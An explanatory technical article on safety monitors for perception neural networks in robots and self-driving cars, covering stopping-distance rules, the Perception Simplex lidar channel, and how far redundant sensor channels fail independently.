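# Monitoring the safety of perception networks: redundant observation or readable rules inside the network

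## What does a safety monitor check, and what changes when it watches a perception network?

A safety monitor is a simple component that observes a machine and triggers a protective action, such as braking, when the machine is about to break a stated safety rule. Engineers have fitted monitors to railway interlockings, excavators, robots and cars. Monitoring is harder when the part that most needs watching is a perception network, a deep neural network that turns data from a camera or a lidar (a laser distance scanner) into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Self-driving cars depend on such networks, as do drones that have to find a safe place to land in a city. If the statement is wrong, the machine bases its next actions on false information.

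### From a hazard to a rule

Monitors come from dependability engineering, which aims to build systems that people can justifiably rely on. Some of its methods prevent faults, or find and remove them before a system goes into service. Monitoring is a form of fault tolerance, which assumes that some faults will remain. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, describes the strictest form, in which the monitor is separate from the main control software and has its own means of observing and intervening, so that an error in the control software cannot spread to it. Other names for such a monitor in the literature are safety bag, safety kernel, guardian agent and emergency layer. Designers keep it simple because it has to be more reliable than the machine it guards.

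The rules come from a hazard analysis. Masson works through one for a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights at night. The analysts modelled the robot's missions as sequences of messages and conditions, then combined each element with guide words such as "no" or "other than". For example, combining "other than" with the step "load the map" gives a deviation in which the operator loads the wrong map and the robot plans a route from it that may cross a prohibited zone. The analysts found 1,623 deviations, of which 97 had harmful effects, and condensed those 97 into ten hazards. Operating rules for the staff addressed five of the hazards, and the robot's mechanical design addressed one. The monitor had to handle the other four: moving at a dangerous speed, being unable to clear the runway, entering a prohibited zone and hitting an obstacle.

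To make a rule such as "the robot must not go too fast" checkable, the engineer rewrites it as a condition on something measurable, here v < v_max, where v is the speed. Breaking the condition counts as a catastrophe, so the monitor has to act earlier, in a band of warning states between v_max minus a margin and v_max. The width of the margin comes from a worst-case calculation that allows for the machine's dynamics and the monitor's delay in detecting and reacting. *SMOF*, a framework that Machin and colleagues built at LAAS and that Masson extended, automates much of this. It searches for an intervention in each warning state that cuts every path to catastrophe, and it also requires that the machine can still reach its other states, which rules out trivial solutions such as never moving.

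For collisions the translation is nearly as direct. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, start from the objective that a robot in a factory must not collide with a human. The low-level rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. With reaction delay t, braking deceleration a, measured distance d and margin m, elementary mechanics gives:

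brake when d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a) + m

A robot moving at 1.4 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs 0.42 + 0.98 = 1.4 metres to stop. With a margin of half a metre, the monitor brakes for anything closer than 1.9 metres. Every quantity in the rule can be measured with an instrument or established by a brake test. The rule protects people without having to identify them, because it stops the robot for any object within that distance.

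Some hazards are harder to monitor, even without a neural network, and what a monitor can observe limits which safety rules it can have. Sterela's robot was originally meant to drive itself off the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. Masson's analysis ruled this out, partly because nobody can observe the battery charge precisely, and the robot might run flat halfway. The replacement rule required the robot's position to be known at all times, so that a person could fetch it.

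### What a perception network is

A small example is enough to show the parts. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, used a LeNet, an old and compact design, to sort pictures of German traffic signs into 43 classes. The picture enters as a grid of numbers, the intensities of red, green and blue at each pixel. It then passes through a series of layers, each made of neurons, and a neuron is no more than a small calculation on numbers from the layer before:

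activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, while the weights w and the offset b are fixed once training ends. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. The "max" function used here, called ReLU, is among the most common of several options. The activations of a whole layer form a vector. In this LeNet, the last layer before the output has 128 neurons, so it turns each picture of a traffic sign into a list of 128 numbers. The output layer converts the list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The scores are usually scaled to look like probabilities, which is misleading because a network can give a wrong answer with a score close to 100 per cent.

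Larger networks that draw labelled boxes around pedestrians and vehicles work on the same principle. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) distinguishes three places a monitor can read from: the input x, the internal representation z and the output y.

A training procedure sets the LeNet's weights and offsets, about 100,000 in total. It goes through labelled examples, 39,200 for the German signs, and adjusts the weights step by step so that the outputs agree better with the labels. Engineers then test the network on pictures held back from training, and neither step requires anyone to write down what a stop sign looks like.

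That convenience is also the root of the safety problem. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examines the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles and finds that it assumes every component has a full specification, against which engineers can verify each step of the design. The paper then asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A set of training pictures is necessarily incomplete, and training a network on it verifies nothing beyond the set itself. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) would let the data complement a list of explicit requirements, but it also finds "pedestrian" hard to specify. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", would leave out someone in a wheelchair, so the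 white paper suggests writing "person" instead to capture what the engineers mean. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still names missing specifications as the reason why safety analysis of perception-based control is hard.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A monitor's mistakes are easy to confuse with those of the perception network it watches. The network is wrong when, for example, it fails to report a pedestrian who is there or reports one who is not. The monitor should then raise an alarm. If it doesn't, that is a missed error. If it raises an alarm when the network is right, that is a false alarm. The missed-error rate is the share of the network's wrong answers for which the monitor raises no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers for which it raises one.

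Suppose a network processes 1,000 images and gets 20 wrong. A monitor that flags 15 of the 20 errors and 49 of the 980 correct answers has a missed-error rate of 25 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 49 of the 64 alarms, about three in four, are needless. Most monitors compare some score with a threshold, and moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other.

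Whether a missed detection or a false one is worse depends on the system that uses the network. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) reports a hazard workshop for SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The participants judged the main hazard to be braking for "ghosts", because a human driver can still brake when SMIRK overlooks someone, whereas needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. The main reason for this ranking no longer applies if the vehicle has no driver.

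### The emergency-braking example

The classical method stops working when we move from the factory robot to the car. Ferreira and colleagues' survey shows this with an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle.

A laser measures the distance to whatever lies ahead, so the monitor could reuse the factory rule. At 50 kilometres per hour, with half a second's delay and a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. That is roughly the gap a driver leaves when following the car in front by a second and a half. Since the laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, the monitor would have to brake to a halt in ordinary traffic. Ferreira and colleagues reject this as too conservative because it would badly reduce the system's availability. Their objection is mainly about usefulness,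 but the SMIRK workshop's concern about rear-end collisions suggests that so much braking would also be unsafe.

The camera image contains the distinction between a pedestrian and a van, but only as a grid of colour intensities, and nobody can state a braking rule in terms of those. The survey calls writing rules this way infeasible. The perception network extracts "pedestrian" from the pixels, but it is the component in doubt.

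The survey concludes that one has to monitor the function that locates pedestrians, and that the safety objectives should be expressed in terms of the network's input, activations or output. The example supports only a narrower conclusion, that the network provides the only measurement for the part of the rule that depends on whether something is a pedestrian. The laser is still useful, and the same survey calls traditional monitoring indispensable for the other sensors.

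### The dilemma

According to the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, a rule-based monitor needs a safety property that someone can express correctly and a redundant source of observation, meaning a second measurement of the same fact that does not pass through the monitored network. Obstacle avoidance meets both requirements, because the braking rule is the safety property and sensors measure distance and speed. The check works the same way whether or not the machine's software contains a neural network. Engineers call this black-box monitoring because the check ignores the component's inner workings.

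When an image classifier reports a yield sign, for example, there is usually no other sensor or software free of machine learning that can confirm it. It is also unclear what a safety property for a single prediction would look like.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, restate the dilemma for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They argue that redundant observation is difficult because computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep networks. A monitor could instead check rules about neuron values or layer activations, but these remain "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". For example, a computer could check almost instantly that neuron 57 stays below 3.2, but no one could say which accident that check prevents.

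The dilemma is sharper for some tasks than for others. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues grant that other sensors are very effective where the task has a geometrical side, such as locating objects, and are pessimistic only about purely semantic tasks such as classification. This way of putting the problem also comes largely from a single group, whose earlier work derived readable rules from hazards. Jérémie Guiochet of LAAS co-wrote the SMOF paper, both Ferreira papers and the 2026 paper, and co-supervised Masson's thesis. Machine-learning researchers started instead by asking whether an input resembles the training data, and Dario and colleagues complain that the communities have worked largely in isolation.

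Monitors learned from data were developed to work without written rules about the world. Such a monitor takes its standard from the network's training data, for instance by recording the activations that occur in training and raising an alarm when a new image produces different ones. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they test. Some check the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, and raise an alarm in fog if the design assumed clear weather. Others look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the network's training data, such as a type of runway that no training image showed. A third group looks for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which this particular network is wrong. These can include a clear picture of an ordinary runway.

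An alarm from a learned monitor therefore means something different from an alarm on the factory robot. It indicates that an image is unusual or that the network is probably mistaken, but not whether anyone is within braking distance. Dario and colleagues list how to translate system safety properties into criteria for the network among the unresolved questions. Building the monitor from the same training data as the network is also a weakness, and for that reason Ferreira and colleagues treated confidence in the monitor itself as an open issue to be settled by experiment.

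## How can a safety rule be checked without looking inside the network?

If there is a second source of observation, a monitor can check the rule directly against the surroundings, without looking inside the network. As the runway robot's speed limit showed, an engineer can turn a hazard into an invariant, a condition that must always hold, and define a warning band that is reached before the invariant is violated. *SMOF* then automates choosing an intervention for that band and proving that it is enough.

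### Choosing an intervention and proving that it works

Masson explains the method using the rule v < v_max. The engineer first replaces the exact speed with three classes: 0 below the warning band, 1 inside it, and 2 at v_max or above. From one step to the next, the class can stay the same or change by one, so the robot cannot get from 0 to 2 without passing through 1. Class 2 is the catastrophic state, and the model has no transitions out of it.

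An intervention consists of an effect and the conditions under which it works. For braking, the effect is that the speed class does not rise at the next step, and the condition is that the robot was in class 0 one step earlier, so it has only just entered the band. If it has been there longer, its true speed may already be just below v_max, and a heavy platform would exceed v_max before the brakes took effect.

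A model checker, which is a program that explores every sequence of states a model permits, then tests two properties:

safety: AG ¬catastrophe

permissiveness: AG EF s, for every non-catastrophic state s

AG means "in every reachable state" and EF means "some continuation leads to". The first line rules out any path to the catastrophe. The second requires that the robot can still reach every state short of the catastrophe from wherever it is. The synthesis program searches a tree of possible assignments of interventions to warning states and cuts off branches that cannot succeed. For the speed rule, it finds a single strategy, braking in class 1.

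The permissiveness property matters for a factory robot from the German company Kuka, whose arm must not be extended while its platform exceeds a certain speed. If the monitor can only brake, it can keep the robot safe, but the robot can never drive fast with its arm folded, even though that would be harmless. SMOF therefore found no strategy that was both safe and permissive. After the engineers added an intervention that blocks the arm from extending, SMOF found a strategy that brakes when the arm is out and blocks the arm when it is folded.

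Sometimes the requirement has to be weakened instead. Sterela's runway robot could stay out of a prohibited zone only by stopping completely, and it could not drive away again after stopping at the edge, so no strategy passed the strict test. Masson weakened the test to EF s, which requires only that each state be reachable from the starting point, and accepted that a person would have to move the robot and restart it.

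The search failed on a realistic model of the same robot's collision rule, which had five zones around the platform that obstacles might occupy and 94 warning states. The thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time, and a faster, incomplete one ran for four minutes and found nothing. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, and the model checker confirmed that it was both safe and permissive, so checking a readable rule was still feasible when finding one automatically was too hard.

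Since SMOF treats each rule separately, a final check merges the models and looks for conflicts, such as one rule requiring braking while another requires acceleration. The runway robot's four rules passed this check. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists a third industrial application, a livestock-feeding robot from the company Kuhn. In each application, the proof applies only to the model, so engineers still have to establish by other means that the brakes work as the model assumes and that the speed reading is correct.

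### A stopping rule in numbers

Take a car at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) that needs half a second to react and then decelerates at 6 metres per second squared. By the factory robot's braking rule, before any margin, it needs:

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The catastrophe is contact with an obstacle while the car is moving. To prevent it, the monitor has to brake before the gap shrinks to 26.25 metres, with allowances for delay between scans and for movement of the obstacle. If the lidar scans ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between scans, so the gap may be that much smaller than the last reading. Stopping takes three seconds in all, and a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in that time. With both allowances, the monitor has to brake once the reading falls to just under 32 metres.

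While driving, the monitor measures the vehicle's speed from the wheels and the distance to the nearest object ahead from the lidar. It uses fixed worst-case values for the reaction time and the deceleration. If the vehicle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, the stopping distance increases from 26.25 to 45 metres.

This calculation does not use the perception network's output, so the monitor will brake at 32 metres even if the network detects a clear road or stops responding. The manufacturer can also retrain the network without changing the safety argument. But the monitor cannot use the network's correct outputs either, so the same rule would stop the car behind every slow van.

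### A simple channel behind a complex one

The simplex architecture is a standard way for control engineers to use a component they cannot verify. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a decision rule switches to a simple, verified controller when safety requires it. The two controllers have different designs because two copies of the complex program would protect against a broken computer but would contain the same programming errors. Of the two, only the simple controller has to be trustworthy.

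This approach is difficult to apply to perception because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey, the simple controller also needs information about the machine's surroundings, and in many settings nobody knows how to get it without machine learning. One option is to give the simple channel a smaller task, as *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does for self-driving cars. Lui Sha co-wrote both this paper and the early papers on simplex.

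They begin with four fatal crashes that have public investigation reports. In three of them, the car failed to detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a road barrier). In the fourth, the system reclassified a pedestrian and ended up ignoring that anyone was there. Four cases are few, but in each one the system failed to account for something in its way.

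A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. Bansal and colleagues show that a path is free of collisions if it stays outside the region each obstacle occupies, which is the same as staying outside the union of those regions. A planner can therefore use a single map of occupied space without labels. Bansal and colleagues also drop each obstacle's exact height and shape, and keep only its distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

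### How the geometric detector works, and where it stops working

Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that uses no training data, supplies this reduced information. A rotating lidar has lasers stacked vertically, so in each direction it returns a column of points that starts on the road and climbs. The algorithm calculates the slope between each point and the one below it. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees up the back of a truck. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the start of an obstacle.

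Because the steps are so few, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles the algorithm will find. At distance D, a beam from a lidar mounted at height H and pointing down by an angle ξ is at this height above the road:

h = H − D · tan ξ

An upright obstacle on level ground is certain to be detected if it is tall enough for two beams to hit it. If only one beam hits it, the slope from the last point on the road must exceed the threshold. Further results cover sloping roads, leaning surfaces, measurement noise and objects with a gap beneath them. For the 64-laser unit on the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo, the minimum detectable height stays below half a metre out to its full 75-metre range. The minimum detectable width at that range is under 18 centimetres. No comparable guarantee exists for a network that detects pedestrians.

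The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range returns a signal. Fog, rain and dust break this assumption, as do very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. The roof lidar on the Waymo cars therefore has a blind area of nearly seven metres, which other, lower lidars would have to cover.
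- A regulation or standard fixes the smallest obstacle that a car must be able to detect.
- The obstacle is standing still or moving away.

The detection distance then sets a speed limit, which is the stopping rule solved for speed. With deceleration a, latency L and a reliable detection distance D, less any safety margin:

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the car in the earlier example, a lidar that reliably detects obstacles at 75 metres allows a speed of about 27 metres per second. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the range would be 7.5 metres and the speed limit would fall to 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. In dense fog, the range would be 75 centimetres, which is less than the lidar's height above the road, so no beam would reach the ground. They leave working out the range in a given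 fog to other research.

### What Perception Simplex does on the road

In normal operation the complex software, which was Baidu's Apollo 5.0 in the experiments, does all the driving. For each obstacle that Depth Clustering finds, the monitor checks whether Apollo has also reported something there. If Apollo hasn't, the monitor calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if they could.

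This solves much of the problem with slow vans. When the network has detected the van, the two channels agree and the monitor leaves Apollo to control how the car follows it. The check now uses the network's output but still doesn't examine its inner workings.

The tradeoff is that the monitor does not respond to objects that the network has detected. Bansal and colleagues discuss a deer that jumps in front of the car. If Apollo misses it, the monitor brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and a map of occupied space does not contain the information needed to decide. So the guarantee does not cover cases where the network detects a pedestrian but wrongly predicts that they will wait.

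The first test used Waymo recordings of 16 scenes in clear weather, which contained 7,565 sightings of obstacles the car might have hit. In an automatic comparison with the human labels, Depth Clustering detected 7,402 of them and apparently missed 163, or about 2 per cent. Bansal and colleagues inspected the 163 by hand. In 153 cases they judged that the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. They concluded that there were no real misses.

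That is a good result, but "none" depends on the judgement of people who were testing their own system and had already seen which cases failed. The sightings aren't independent either, since all ten of the split boxes belonged to the same vehicle in successive frames. The Waymo test also counted only misses, not how often Depth Clustering reports an obstacle on an empty road, which matters just as much for a system that brakes on disagreement.

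The second test was a simulation in which a vehicle blocked the car's path and the experimenters deleted that vehicle from Apollo's output. They ran each combination of eight starting speeds and ten distances ten times. For comparison, they ran the same scenarios with a car that braked from the first instant, the best any monitor could achieve. The formula gave a speed limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour). The monitored car did exactly as well as the ideal one at the starting speeds below this limit (5, 10 and 15 metres per second), but had more collisions above it.

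The limit of 17.7 corresponds to a detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Beyond about 21 metres, its 32 beams are so far apart that the back of a saloon car can fit between them. A denser lidar would raise the limit. The formula's worst-case computing time of 10 milliseconds looks too optimistic, because the slowest measured times for detection and fault handling add up to 48 milliseconds. Correcting this lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4.

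### Comparing the network's output with another sensor

Perception Simplex compares two lists of obstacles. Other checks compare a network's output with data from a second sensor in more detail, but usually without a proof of which errors they will detect.

One kind of check applies to semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a label such as "road", "car" or "building". According to Ferreira and colleagues' survey, *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Berrio and colleagues, 2018) used an additional lidar to test whether the labels are consistent with the geometry of the scene, and so to measure the network's accuracy while it runs. If the network labels a patch of the image "road" but the lidar points in that patch form an upright surface, either the label or the lidar measurement is wrong. The geometry gives much less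 reason for an alarm when the network labels a bus "building", because both have upright surfaces.

Another check uses two cameras side by side. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, noticed that object detectors often find a car in one camera's image and miss it in the other's, even though the two images look almost the same. They turned this inconsistency into a test:

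1. Run the detector on the left and the right image.
2. Calculate how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images. An ordinary matching algorithm can do this without knowing what the objects are.
3. Move the boxes found in the right image to where they should be in the left one.
4. Treat every moved box that has no counterpart in the left image as a possible missed car.
5. Let a small classifier sort the real misses from the false leads, using the position and size of the box and how far it overlaps with others.

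The whole system was trained on images from a video game and tested with three detectors on KITTI, a set of recordings from real streets. Its average precision, a score that reaches 1 when a check ranks every real miss above every false alarm, was between 0.77 and 0.88. A variant, which looked for cars that the detector had found a moment earlier and then lost, scored between 0.87 and 0.94. With the most accurate detector, one check flagged 1,509 errors and the other 1,335, but only 493 errors were flagged by both, so the two checks complement each other.

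These scores measure how well the classifier sorts the candidates, and a car can only become a candidate if the detector has found it at least once. If the detector misses 100 cars in the left image and finds 60 of them in the right, the check can catch at most 60. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch a car the detector never detects. A type of vehicle missing from the training data might well be such a case, and it would be among the most important for a safety monitor to catch. The researchers present the method mainly as a way to search a fleet's recordings for failures, which it suits better. Both images also go through the same network, so the second camera adds another view of the scene but is not a redundant observation in the strict sense. How often two channels fail together is a separate question that also arises with lidar.

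### What geometry leaves open

Lidars and pairs of cameras measure where surfaces are. A program can use these measurements to detect an object and calculate its position, distance, size and, after several scans, speed. A monitor can then detect when the network's output contradicts any of these facts. A monitor can't check facts about meaning from geometry alone, because two scenes can have the same geometry and call for different behaviour.

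Misread traffic signs are the clearest example of errors that a geometric check can miss. Signs for speed limits of 30 and 80 may be discs of the same size on the same kind of post. A lidar can confirm that there is a disc, but its distance readings do not show whether the network has confused the two numbers. A digital map could confirm the limit on a permanent sign, but not on one that road workers put up that morning.

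It is even harder to know what a person will do next, since no sensor measures it. Bansal and colleagues replace the prediction with a worst case by calculating the whole region an obstacle could reach, given its current speed and maximum acceleration. This keeps the rule geometric but makes it cautious. The car in the earlier example needs three seconds to stop. Someone who might step out at 2 metres per second could cover 6 metres in that time, so a monitor that allowed for this would brake for many people simply walking along the pavement. Perception Simplex applies the worst case only to people the network has missed, which makes the caution practical.

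A monitor can sometimes use an object's height instead of identifying the object. Sterela's robot measures runway lamps by passing a sensor arm 15 to 20 centimetres above them, so it must get close to lamps but keep away from people. The original two lidars, mounted low on the platform, could not distinguish lamps from people. Masson describes how the designers added a third lidar on the arm. If a low lidar detects an object and the high one does not, the object is at most 20 centimetres tall, and the monitor treats it as a lamp. The monitor stops the robot for tall objects but only restricts steering towards low ones.

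The rule involves no network, and anybody can still read it. The substitution works because an airfield closed for the night contains few kinds of object, and the designers could assume that low ones do not move. It also relies on people standing up. Masson's thesis opens with a 2016 accident in which a surveillance robot at a shopping centre drove into a toddler who had fallen over, after failing to detect him. Height alone will not identify a pedestrian on a public road, where some low objects move and some tall ones are fixed.

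The methods that label lidar points by class well are themselves deep networks, as *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) makes clear, so a monitor that uses one to confirm the label "pedestrian" is checking one network against another. Researchers have also evaluated these methods largely on clean data.

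## How independent is a second source of observation?

A second source of observation helps only when it is right while the first is wrong. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does a lidar channel. Multiplying these rates to get a joint miss rate of one in a million is valid only if the channels fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. In a common-cause failure, one condition, such as dense fog, makes both channels fail at once.

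### Why the failure rates do not multiply

Some scenes are harder than others. Let X be a scene drawn at random from those the car meets, a(X) the chance that the camera channel misses the pedestrian in it, and b(X) the same chance for the lidar channel. Assume that once the scene is fixed, the two misses are separate accidents, so the chance of both is a(X) times b(X). Averaging over all scenes gives:

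P(both miss) = E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E is the average over scenes. The covariance, Cov, is positive when scenes that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, developed this model in the 1980s for pairs of computer programs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) builds on it.

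Now suppose that all of the camera's misses fall in the 1 per cent of scenes that are hard for it, where it misses 1 pedestrian in 10. That gives the average of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the lidar channel has the same record. The result depends on how many of the hard scenes the two have in common:

| Share of the camera's hard scenes that are also hard for the lidar | Both miss | Compared with independence |
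|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as often |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times as often |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Equal |
| None | Never | Better |

In the first row, the second channel removes nine out of ten misses, which is a worthwhile improvement, but multiplying the rates would have predicted 999 out of 1,000. The last row shows why it helps to choose sensors that work on different physical principles.

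Finding out which row applies is also expensive. By a standard statistical rule, about 3,000 test scenes without a miss give 95 per cent confidence that a channel misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Showing directly that both channels miss the same pedestrian in fewer than 1 in a million scenes takes about three million scenes. Someone also has to establish by other means who was standing in each scene, because when both channels miss a pedestrian they agree, and the miss does not appear in a log of disagreements.

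### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence involved ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. The hoped-for gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

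Students at the universities of Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.0007.

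If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. Some pairs failed together far more often than the total suggests. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a particular version from California failed on all of them too, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the two were independent.

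The programs could fail on the same input without any programmer copying another. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. An input that depended on the forgotten case was a hard scene in the sense of the formula.

Algirdas Avizienis, who invented the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own experiments had either produced less reliable programs or not reported failure rates, and that none had tested independence statistically. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, did test independence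 and also rejected it, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended. I find the reply convincing on independence, though it leaves open how much a better process would reduce the correlation. Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

The reply also reports a result in favour of redundancy, that groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the group rate calculated from their individual rates would have been about 0.000001.

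One of the critics' objections matters more for a safety monitor than it did for a voter. Mark Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if its versions fail in similar ways, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any failure of the majority. Their count was reasonable, since a system that produces no answer has also failed. But a car that brakes whenever its channels disagree is protected if one channel wrongly reports a lorry and the other wrongly reports a bridge. It is not protected if both channels miss a pedestrian and report an empty road, because they then agree.

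### How often networks make the same mistake

Networks can also fail together because their developers often train them on the same or similar data. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) predicts that models make similar errors when they share features that are highly predictive of the answer. Its experiments on house prices were consistent with this prediction, and the errors of its two neural networks were strongly correlated. It also measures correlations between image classifiers.

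For vision, researchers often use a statistic called error consistency. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike the usual training data, defines it as the agreement between two observers about which images they get right, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images. Comparing vision models with people gave values between 0.15 and 0.45, which *LAION-C* describes as quite a large difference in behaviour.

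For a safety case, those values are high. If two channels have the same error rate p, rearranging the definition gives:

P(both wrong) = p² + κ·p·(1 − p)

With p at 20 per cent, a κ of 0.1 raises the joint error rate from 4 to 5.6 per cent, which hardly matters. With p at 1 in 1,000, the same κ raises it from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the hundredfold increase in the first row of the table. A κ of 0.15 would raise it 150 times. We shouldn't apply the benchmark's values directly to a car, since they come from deliberately difficult images and κ may differ where errors are rare. But a correlation that sounds small can remove nearly all of the benefit expected from multiplying the two error rates.

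Better models may not make errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models are more likely to make the same errors when they share a developer or architecture, and also when they are more accurate. One possible explanation is that as models improve, their remaining errors increasingly fall on cases that are hard for every model. The study covers only language models, so it suggests a risk for perception networks but does not measure it.

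There are reasons to expect the errors of a camera network and a lidar network to be less correlated. Darkness impairs a camera, but a lidar supplies its own light. A picture of a car can fool a camera network, but a lidar can measure that the picture is flat. However, fog and heavy rain impair both sensors, a parked van can hide a child from both, and the developers may have trained both networks on recordings from the same drives, which lack the same rare situations. Separate accuracy figures for the two detectors don't show which effect is larger. Finding out requires data on both detectors' errors on the same scenes, ideally broken down by weather, distance and type of object.

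### The developers' case for separate channels

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its safety argument on separate channels. In its True Redundancy design, one subsystem builds a complete picture of the surroundings from cameras alone, and the other builds one from radar and lidar. Many other developers fuse the sensor data early into a single picture, which can be more accurate but gives engineers only one picture to test.

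Separate channels are attractive mainly because they reduce the amount of testing needed. If each one makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the errors are independent, both are wrong in the same hour once in 100 million hours. A fleet can check the first figure in a reasonable time, but not the second. Mobileye's 2017 safety model relaxes the independence assumption, requiring only that the chance of a joint error be at most c times the product of the separate chances, for some modest number c.

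This is a sensible way to set out the argument, and it makes clear that c is the number that matters. In the worked example c was 100, although each channel looked excellent by itself. An engineer who can show that c is below 5 has a strong case, but that requires data on joint errors, and collecting those data means doing the testing that the argument was supposed to avoid. Engineers may be able to get around this by testing intensively in the conditions most likely to defeat both channels, but they would have to identify those conditions first.

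The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has a similar rule. It grades safety requirements from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers may split a D requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to grade B, which saves a great deal of work, but they must analyze dependent failures to show that the elements are sufficiently independent. This analysis covers common causes, such as a shared power supply, and cascading failures, in which one element makes the other fail.

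An analysis of whether two perception networks fail independently would have to cover shared hardware, such as a power supply, and also shared training images, shared labelling instructions and scenes that are hard for both. Engineers can trace a shared power supply on a circuit diagram, but the last three don't appear on any diagram. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend diversity for systems with machine-learned components, but say that engineers should not assume failures are independent and should, where possible, use experimental data on how correlated they are.

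### A channel simple enough to be perfect

One way to avoid the covariance comes from nuclear engineering. The British power station Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so the claim made for it was only that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, not that it was free of faults. The secondary one is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby examine how that possibility affects the reliability that can be claimed for the two systems together.

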